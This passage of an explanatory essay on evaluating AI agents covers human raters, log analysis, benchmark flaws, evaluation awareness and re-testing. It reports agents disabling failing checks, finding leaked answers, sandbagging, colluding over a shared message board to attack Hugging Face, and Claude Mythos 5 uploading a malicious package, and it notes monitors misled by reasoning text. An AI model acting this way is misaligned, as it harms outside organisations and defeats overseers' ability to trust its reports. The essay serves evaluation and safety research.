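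The best agent succeeded in 57.0 per cent of episodes with a replayed setter and 59.0 per cent with a live one, and both methods ranked the agents in the same order. The researchers suggest that the live score was higher because a live person can step out of the agent's way, which a replayed one can't.

However, the raters also scored the live sessions from recordings, using the same software. The study therefore shows that a replayed partner can stand in for a live one, but it doesn't compare a viewer's verdict with that of the person who gave the instruction. The researchers also excluded two types of request from the replayed test, "hand me" and "do two things in a row", because a replayed setter couldn't respond to the agent. So the close agreement applies to tasks that involve little cooperation.

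*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the missing comparison. This time the live score came from people's judgements while they interacted with the agent. For the recorded score, the researchers chose 160 scenarios from sessions between two people, ten in each of 16 categories. They replayed each session up to a chosen moment, such as just after the instruction, and then let the agent take over. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and raters marked each agent's 1,600 videos as successes or failures. The recorded score therefore depended on both a re-test under controlled conditions and judgement by video.

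The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the agents in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Viewers' verdicts on the recordings had a correlation of 0.81 with the live results, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks scored by a program and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agent predicted human players' actions. The recorded test also took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing required.

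A correlation of 0.81 leaves some disagreement between the live and recorded tests, and the live test wasn't always the better guide. People tended to give struggling agents easier instructions, which made weak agents look better than they were. In the recorded test, every agent faced the same scenarios. The researchers had also sorted those scenarios by skill, which made it easier to see what each agent was good at.

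But the recorded test left out much of what makes working with a person difficult. Once the agent took over, the replayed setter stood still and said nothing, so the scenarios couldn't include a conversation or the handing over of an object. The test also hid how slow the agents were, because the simulation could wait for the agent to choose each action. DeepMind's best agent was too large to take part in live tests, and many of the others ran at about half the necessary speed. In the recorded test, a slow agent could earn full marks for work that would have frustrated a live partner.

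Guessing was also hard to spot in a single video. The researchers built one agent without vision, and it did reasonably well on questions about the room, presumably because many questions had only a few likely answers and the agent had learned which were most common. A rater who saw it answer "yes" correctly had no reason to fail it. The researchers could see the weakness when they separated the scores by category, because the agent failed nearly every task that required moving something.

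### How often raters are wrong

In the 2020 study, some episodes had several raters. Individual ratings matched the majority verdict about 88 per cent of the time for human solvers and 92 per cent for human setters. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. Raters can also agree and be wrong.

Abramson and colleagues had a better test. They slipped in reference episodes with known answers and found that raters achieved close to 90 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on true successes and their accuracy on true failures. They considered the resulting noise small, and for comparing the agents of 2022 it probably was. It becomes more serious as agents improve. Let p be the share of runs in which an agent really succeeds, and suppose that raters wrongly fail 10 per cent of good runs and wrongly pass 10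 per cent of bad ones. The success rate they report will be

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time will appear to succeed 58 per cent of the time, which is close enough. But an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time will appear to succeed only 89 per cent of the time, and most of the runs that raters mark as failures will have succeeded.

Human players scored about 73 per cent on average on the recorded scenarios, although experts could get close to 100. To find out why, the researchers examined 100 cases in which raters had marked a human player as failing. In 59 of them the player was at fault, most often because they made no attempt (25) or were clumsy and inattentive (19). The other 41 were due to the rating. Raters had marked a plain success as a failure in 11 cases and applied too strict a standard in 15, for example by rejecting a row of potted plants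 because some were lying on their sides. The remaining 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about whether an object was pink or how many objects were in view.

That breakdown covers only runs that raters failed, so it can't show why they passed bad ones. Those false positives matter more for judging safety, and they probably have different causes. Being too strict about potted plants will rarely lead a rater to pass a bad run, but skipping ahead might, because the rater could miss the moment when the agent broke something.

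### Robots and computer screens

DeepMind's recorded scenarios depend on restoring the playroom to exactly the same state each time an agent takes over. Abramson and colleagues expect this to be impractical outside a simulation. A laboratory can show raters film of a household robot, but it can't put every object in a real kitchen back exactly where it was, so two robots never face quite the same task. Differences in the setting add to the raters' errors, so the laboratory needs more trials to tell two similar robots apart.

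Agents that operate a computer are an intermediate case. Engineers can save a virtual computer's state and restore it for each attempt, but they can't do the same for a live website the agent visits. The value of a replay also depends on how the agent acts. The Minecraft agents used only the equivalent of a mouse and keyboard, so everything they did happened on screen, at least in principle. The kettle shop's agent could also make background calls. If the shop limited it to a mouse and keyboard, the careless agent would have to open the customer's page and type "verified" into the identity field, and a reviewer who knew the rules would have a chance to see it.

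## The case for reading the logs

Most agents act through tool calls, which a log records but a video would not show. The log usually also includes the reasoning text that came before each call. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to analyse logs before anyone relies on a benchmark score, though they don't claim that this is sufficient.

### Three inferences from a score

A company that hears an agent passed 80 per cent of a benchmark's tasks is likely to conclude that the agent has the ability the benchmark tests, will be useful at work, and is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues searched hundreds of public logs, as well as reports by METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others, for cases where these inferences fail.

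An agent's score can overstate or understate its ability. Some agents score too high because they find a shortcut, and some have even changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Scores can also be too low for reasons other than lack of ability. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, improved an agent's performance on a hacking test by 10 per cent by installing software packages that the standard setup lacked. Some models refuse a task, and the benchmark counts the refusal as a failure. OpenAI's model o3 once reasoned that it should answer science questions wrongly on purpose, because doing too well might count against it.

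An accurate measure of an agent's ability can still be a poor guide to its usefulness. Many benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed time or number of steps, so a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in score. On one set of hacking tasks, performance kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million, which suggests that tests with tighter budgets understate what the same agents could do in practice. A reader of the logs can see whether an agent had no more approaches to try or was still working when it reached the limit.

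An agent's score is not enough to judge its safety when runs with the same score carry different risks. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a branch of the project's code both get a zero. Passing runs can also differ. In another test, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its answer was the same as that of a model that had never considered doing so.

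### Four principles

Kirgis and colleagues think questions such as "did the agent cheat?" are too vague to guide a search through logs, so they propose four principles instead.

An evaluator should first choose which of the three inferences to test, because that choice determines how much proof is needed. A search for deleted databases needs only a few confirmed cases, and false alarms are easy to discard by hand, so the search should be broad enough to miss as little as possible. Estimating how much a habit contributes to success requires keeping both false alarms and misses low, since either could bias the estimate.

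The next step is to confirm that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. To decide whether an agent broke the rules, an evaluator needs the full instructions the agent received. In the kettle shop, if the log left out the refund policy, the careless run would look like efficient service.

The evaluator then writes a rubric, a set of plain-language conditions that a run must meet to count as an instance of the behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading examples, and narrowing the question until the conditions are necessary and sufficient. If an AI model applies the rubric, people should check its labels, preferably on logs that were not used to write the rubric.

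Finally, the evaluator relates the labels to the results. If nearly all the cheating took place in runs that failed anyway, it hasn't inflated the score. To measure how strongly a behaviour goes with success, the evaluator can calculate a risk ratio:

RR = P(success | behaviour) / P(success | no behaviour)

Suppose agents double-checked their work in 50 runs and succeeded in 40 of them, but succeeded in 50 of the 100 runs where they didn't double-check. The risk ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Agents might double-check more often on easy tasks, so this ratio doesn't show that double-checking helps. Statistical controls can reduce that problem, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without something close to an experiment.

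### Half of an airline benchmark

To demonstrate the method, they applied it to the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their measure was the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task five times out of five. If an agent attempts task i nᵢ times and succeeds cᵢ times, the estimate over T tasks is

pass∧5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

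where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each fraction is the share of all possible sets of five attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task will score only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that the stronger models failed relatively often, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Two AI judges then read the logs of failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key to find failures caused by the benchmark. One flagged 35 tasks and the other 33, some of which were sound, so the researchers checked every task by hand.

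They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket when the customer had no qualifying reason. In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

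Removing the flawed tasks raised the agents' average five-out-of-five success rate from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Exactly half the tasks were flawed, so the average on those tasks was 1.6 per cent, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8. On this measure, even good agents failed nearly all the flawed tasks.

This approach risks circularity because the researchers looked for flaws among the tasks that agents failed, and dropping hard tasks raises the average score even if those tasks are sound. But they identified a specific fault in each task they removed. The researchers did not know that a team at Amazon had also reviewed the benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on the researchers' list. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the true number of flawed tasks is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

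The second part of the study examined safety in use. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. An AI judge counted the agent as persuaded only if a rule clearly forbade the request, the customer pushed for it, and the agent then gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same five-out-of-five success rate, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

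An improper refund would normally fail the run, because it changes the database. But the benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that issues improper refunds and to one that makes a booking error. An airline would care about the difference, because customers would soon learn which agent they could pressure into a refund. The fourfold figure is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks, and both models are now old.

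### Shortcuts and wrong credit cards

Log inspection has turned up similar problems on other benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then used an AI tool to search the logs for shortcuts, violated instructions and other behaviour, and checked a sample of what it flagged.

In eight runs on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, some of them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In other logs, agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details.

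They also found that the agents weren't always to blame for their failures. In roughly 40 per cent of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find an answer, but the scaffold had its own instructions for that case. Some models therefore explained why they weren't answering, and the benchmark marked the explanation wrong.

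A scaffold that came with τ-bench showed the agent worked examples to learn from, and some of these were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they noticed this in the logs. They had to discard the results, although the scores alone had given them no reason to.

In 2025, CAISI, the AI centre within the US standards institute NIST, searched its old logs for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag, GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the solution on the internet three times, and o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code in which someone had already fixed the problem. o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without a proper fix, in one case by disabling the check that was failing.

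These cases would barely change a score, since they affect only five of 498 tasks, or 1 per cent. The problem was more common on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a specified vulnerability. One task required the agent to send a specially crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the automatic grader passed the run. Several models found such loopholes, often in the same few tasks.

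Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Under the fourth principle of Kirgis and colleagues, these guesses don't threaten the scores. They could still matter to someone who wants to know what the models will try when they get stuck, and an outcome check would not record them.

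It is less clear whether all this counts as cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the Cybench instructions didn't forbid agents to look up solutions, and that the CVE-Bench instructions didn't tell them to use the specified vulnerability. GPT-4o brought down the server as asked, using a method the instructions hadn't ruled out. CAISI has since rewritten its rules, taken its coding tests offline and restricted internet access in its hacking tests. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers, which had been judging agents against the same ambiguous instructions.

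### Why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face

In these reviews, readers were mostly looking for behaviour that they could describe in advance. It is much harder to work out from logs what happened in an unexpected event and why. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and in the messages that the agents sent one another.

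Each ExploitGym task gave an agent a program to attack, a specific vulnerability to use and a flag to retrieve. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the vulnerability doesn't allow the attack. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

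Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. More than a day later, agents broke into a site that hosts datasets and downloaded private ones. Someone who knew only what the agents did, and not what they had already worked out, would probably conclude that they were after the answers.

The reasoning text and the messages supply a better explanation. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would go through their logs and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

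To study motives more systematically, the investigators had AI analysts examine the logs of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
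| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they judged that about 60 were looking for the scorer and about 30 for solutions or earlier attempts. METR cautions that it didn't have time to check these labels carefully and that the two motives often overlapped.

The logs also contain evidence of what the agents knew. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds. One acknowledged that it was exceeding its scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This matters for deciding what to fix, because clearer instructions might help an agent that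 didn't realise it was attacking a real company, but these agents understood the limits of their task and ignored them.

### Missing logs and unreliable readers

The investigators nearly had to rely on a much less complete record. On their first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they later randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

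OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Some were already in the first set. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Most transcripts still had small gaps, often because the agent's virtual computer had reset and erased its recent history. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small.

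People couldn't have read all these logs, many of which ran to several million tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read 1,300 logs of just one million tokens each. The investigators instead spent around $400,000 in computing credits on AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages of findings.

Those analysts made serious errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in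 the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any.

The outline of events is much more reliable than the percentages for motives. The investigators read many messages themselves, and a person can verify that an agent wrote a particular sentence. The count of motives depends on an AI model's interpretation of long and often cryptic reasoning.

### What Claude took to be real

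An evaluator can read an agent's reasoning text correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the agent. Anthropic had to revise its account of its own incidents for this reason. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The tests' instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misconduct.

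In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements when judging what they believed. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One, which belonged to a security company, leaked its login details, and Claude used them to get into the company's database.

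Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its steps. When security scanners installed the package, for example, it took them for actors in the exercise.

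Anthropic then re-ran the model from points in the recorded run after changing the evidence. At one of these points, Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs without signs of a real network and about 88 per cent of runs with them. Yet it carried on in about 45 per cent of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. So the belief that Mythos 5 kept stating in its reasoning text doesn't explain its behaviour very well.

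Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and describes the problem as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. The model's internals showed hints of doubts that it hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers that result inconclusive on its own.

In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it off limits and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Its apparent good judgement may therefore have been luck, which nobody could have learned from a closer reading of the log.

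The reasoning text was a better guide with Claude Opus 4.7. That model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and was within reach. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as its stated reasoning suggested it would. Despite the failure with Mythos 5, Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and models' answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

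METR's explanation of the Hugging Face attack could be wrong in the same way. OpenAI had locked away the main model, so the investigators couldn't re-run it to test whether the agents would have behaved differently if they had known that no scorer would read their logs. But the agents' behaviour fits their stated reasons. They already knew how to produce the flags, yet they kept looking for ways to make a flag appear legitimately obtained, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer. This would make little sense unless they believed the scorer was strict. Mythos 5's stated belief fits its behaviour less well, since it went looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and it would be strange for a simulated exercise to require that.

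### Three objections

Kirgis and colleagues consider three arguments against making log analysis a standard part of evaluation. One is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead, since scores will be valid if the tasks are sound and the graders can't be fooled. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but reply that no designer can foresee everything a capable agent will try.

The evidence favours reading the logs, at least for new benchmarks and new models. In one benchmark that many researchers had used, half of the airline tasks were flawed. CAISI caught only two models using online solutions to solve Cybench puzzles, and both were among the newer and more capable ones. Still, many of the remedies were changes to the benchmark. CAISI cut off internet access and rewrote its instructions, and CVE-Bench's developers closed loopholes in its tasks. Once someone has read enough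 logs to find and fix the faults, an evaluator might reasonably rely on scores for routine comparisons and return to the logs when a new model arrives or a result looks odd.

The second argument is that "a win is a win". Kirgis and colleagues reply that benchmarks are meant to predict behaviour in use. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks, but weaker where the result is all anyone wants and a program can check it completely, as with the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even then, the check doesn't cover how the agent got the result. ExploitGym's scores would have shown which agents captured their flags, but not that 700 of them had attacked another company.

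The third and most serious argument against reading logs is that long ones require AI readers, which also make mistakes, so someone has to evaluate the readers, then check that evaluation, and so on without end. Reading is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more tasks or more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. They add that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs.

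Having a person check the steps an AI reader cites works well for narrow questions. If the reader reports that an agent found a flag on the internet, a person can look at the cited step and confirm the claim in about a minute, without needing another AI to check the first. The method works poorly for questions about motive or belief, where the reader has to interpret the agent's own account. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning text and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

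Human checks also do little to catch cases that an AI reader misses. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It relied on an AI agent to locate the relevant tests, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious.

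## The case for looking beyond any recording

A perfect reader with a complete log would know everything an agent did in the situations it met, but not what it would do in others. Some evaluators therefore want to go beyond recordings by changing the situation and running the agent again, checking its work firsthand, or examining the numerical activity inside the model.

### Different agents, identical recordings

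The two refund agents described earlier differ only when a customer is angry, so no log of a polite customer can tell them apart. The same problem arises with any recording. Suppose an evaluator records an agent on a set of tasks, and let D contain every situation those runs could reach, where a situation is a task x together with the run so far, τ. Two agents with policies π_A and π_B act alike in those situations if

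π_A(· | x, τ) = π_B(· | x, τ) for every (x, τ) in D

Both agents then produce any given recording R with the same probability, whatever they do outside D. Bayes' rule gives the odds that R came from A rather than B:

P(A | R) / P(B | R) = [P(R | A) / P(R | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The ratio P(R | A) / P(R | B) equals 1, so the recording doesn't change the odds of A versus B. Neither a better judge nor a thousand more runs of the same tasks can change this. Reasoning text doesn't help either, because it is part of the run and both agents write it with the same probabilities.

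Few people would dispute the algebra, but people disagree about how likely an agent like B is and how much the situations outside D matter. An employer can't rule out that a candidate who seems honest in every interview will steal at work, but long experience of people makes hiring the candidate a reasonable risk. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, and researchers have found several that had learned something quite different from what their runs suggested.

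### A coin and a villager

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent towards whatever earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably, and a viewer would naturally have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin.

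The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. It had learned to move to the right, which during training required the same actions as getting the coin, so no recording of a training level could have shown which goal it had learned. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

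Even with the coin moved, a score alone could make an agent look partly successful, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent with the usual training collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while the baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of such an agent doesn't represent the coin at all.

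Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But someone first had to think of moving the coin, and evaluators usually don't know which feature of their tests to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training runs indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

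In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found a stranger case in VPT, a larger Minecraft agent. Other agents have been built from VPT, including some in the BASALT contest. It was trained on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. Its ordinary runs look sensible and much alike. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and begins crafting.

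The researchers suspected that VPT might recognise trees by superficial features, as vision models often do, so they looked for villagers in brown clothes standing under leaves. In ordinary villages VPT sometimes attacked one, but the villager ran off and VPT stopped attacking. The researchers then fenced a villager in with invisible blocks and placed leaves and logs overhead. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes VPT killed the villager with about 20 punches, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk.

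This was an interpretability study, which examines a model's inner workings, but the discovery came from changing the scene. Jucys and colleagues also mapped which earlier frames VPT relied on and switched off small parts of its network one at a time. Those measurements gave clues about how the agent keeps track of a long task with six seconds of memory, but they didn't lead to the discovery about the villager.

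### What a clean record rules out

Some behaviour is hard to record because it is rare. When Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, it picked them up, dropped them and went off to chop trees. The researchers hadn't started recording, and they needed more than 500 further episodes to see this happen again.

A short calculation shows how little a clean record can rule out. Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, independently each time. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

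(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. If a shop's agent handled 10,000 refunds a month and got 100 of them wrong, it would pass a 300-run test about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs. VPT takes about 15 minutes of processor time per run, so 30,000 runs would take about 7,500 hours.

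The bound holds only if the judge catches every bad run. If the judge catches only 70 per cent of bad runs, like the one in the earlier refund example, the bound after 300 passes is about 1.4 per cent. The runs must also be independent, and an evaluator may learn little about a sixth task from 300 attempts at the same five.

Failures this rare do occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document that accompanied the model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. An evaluator who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

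Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels. That puts the upper bound on the rate of false labels at 0.015 per cent, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo measured without the explanation. Even 20,000 clean runs support a bound only for conditions like those tested.

### When a model can tell it is in a test

Every test recording shows a situation that someone arranged to see what the agent would do. An agent that can detect this may behave differently in ordinary work, and more test recordings won't reveal the difference. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

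One way to measure this is to ask models about transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each one, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether a user or a scorer would receive the output. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

The researchers summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

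These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. In one of the study's experiments, all the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so a sample with more of those conversations would give different results. The test transcripts also included many short questions and answers, which may be easy to recognise as exam questions. A model that can spot a test when asked might not consider the possibility unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on what models would notice on their own, provided that the models answer honestly.

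Apollo measured how often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text mentioned, unprompted, that the model was in a test. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, this happened in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

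A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation, so a model that believes nothing is at stake may act worse in a test than at work. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises, the model often considered that its surroundings might be fake. OpenAI reports that the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's actions.

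The size of the effect is uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far produced only modest changes in behaviour. Anthropic had been more cautious in October 2025, when it withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. According to the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2025), Haiku had often written that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it was aware of this even when it didn't say so in writing.

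### Changing the conditions

A re-test is most useful when the evaluator changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, earlier attempts at the task had failed and the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. Language models simulated every outside system, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

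Either set of logs alone would have given a misleading picture of the model. Together they show that a clear rule prevents most of the attacks. Developers can act on this, because real users often leave such rules unstated.

Comparing runs can also reveal an influence that the reasoning text omits. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning text contained what looked like an independent rationale. Someone who read only one log would have had no reason to doubt that rationale.

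To make its tests more like real work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had Astra or its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there, and simulated the results of their tool calls. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's.

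This comes closer to ordinary use than an invented scenario, but the imitation was imperfect. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning text showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original runs, which came from several models. OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model had written about a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Those tasks could still include some in which a model recognised a test without writing about it.

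### Judges that check for themselves

Sometimes the missing evidence is about the agent's work rather than its character. If an agent claims to have changed a setting, the screenshots may show only a closed menu, but a judge with access to the computer can open the menu and check the setting.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAGEN, a judge that can look beyond the recording. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict if these are enough. If not, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or operates the computer to find out what changed. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions so that mistaken claims in the agent's reasoning text are less likely to sway the judge.

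The researchers tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks, with people deciding which attempts had really succeeded. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the judging in each case:

| What the judge could use | Accuracy on a strong agent's runs | Accuracy on a weak agent's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot only | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| VAGEN: the recording, plus access to the computer | 92.9% | 93.4% |

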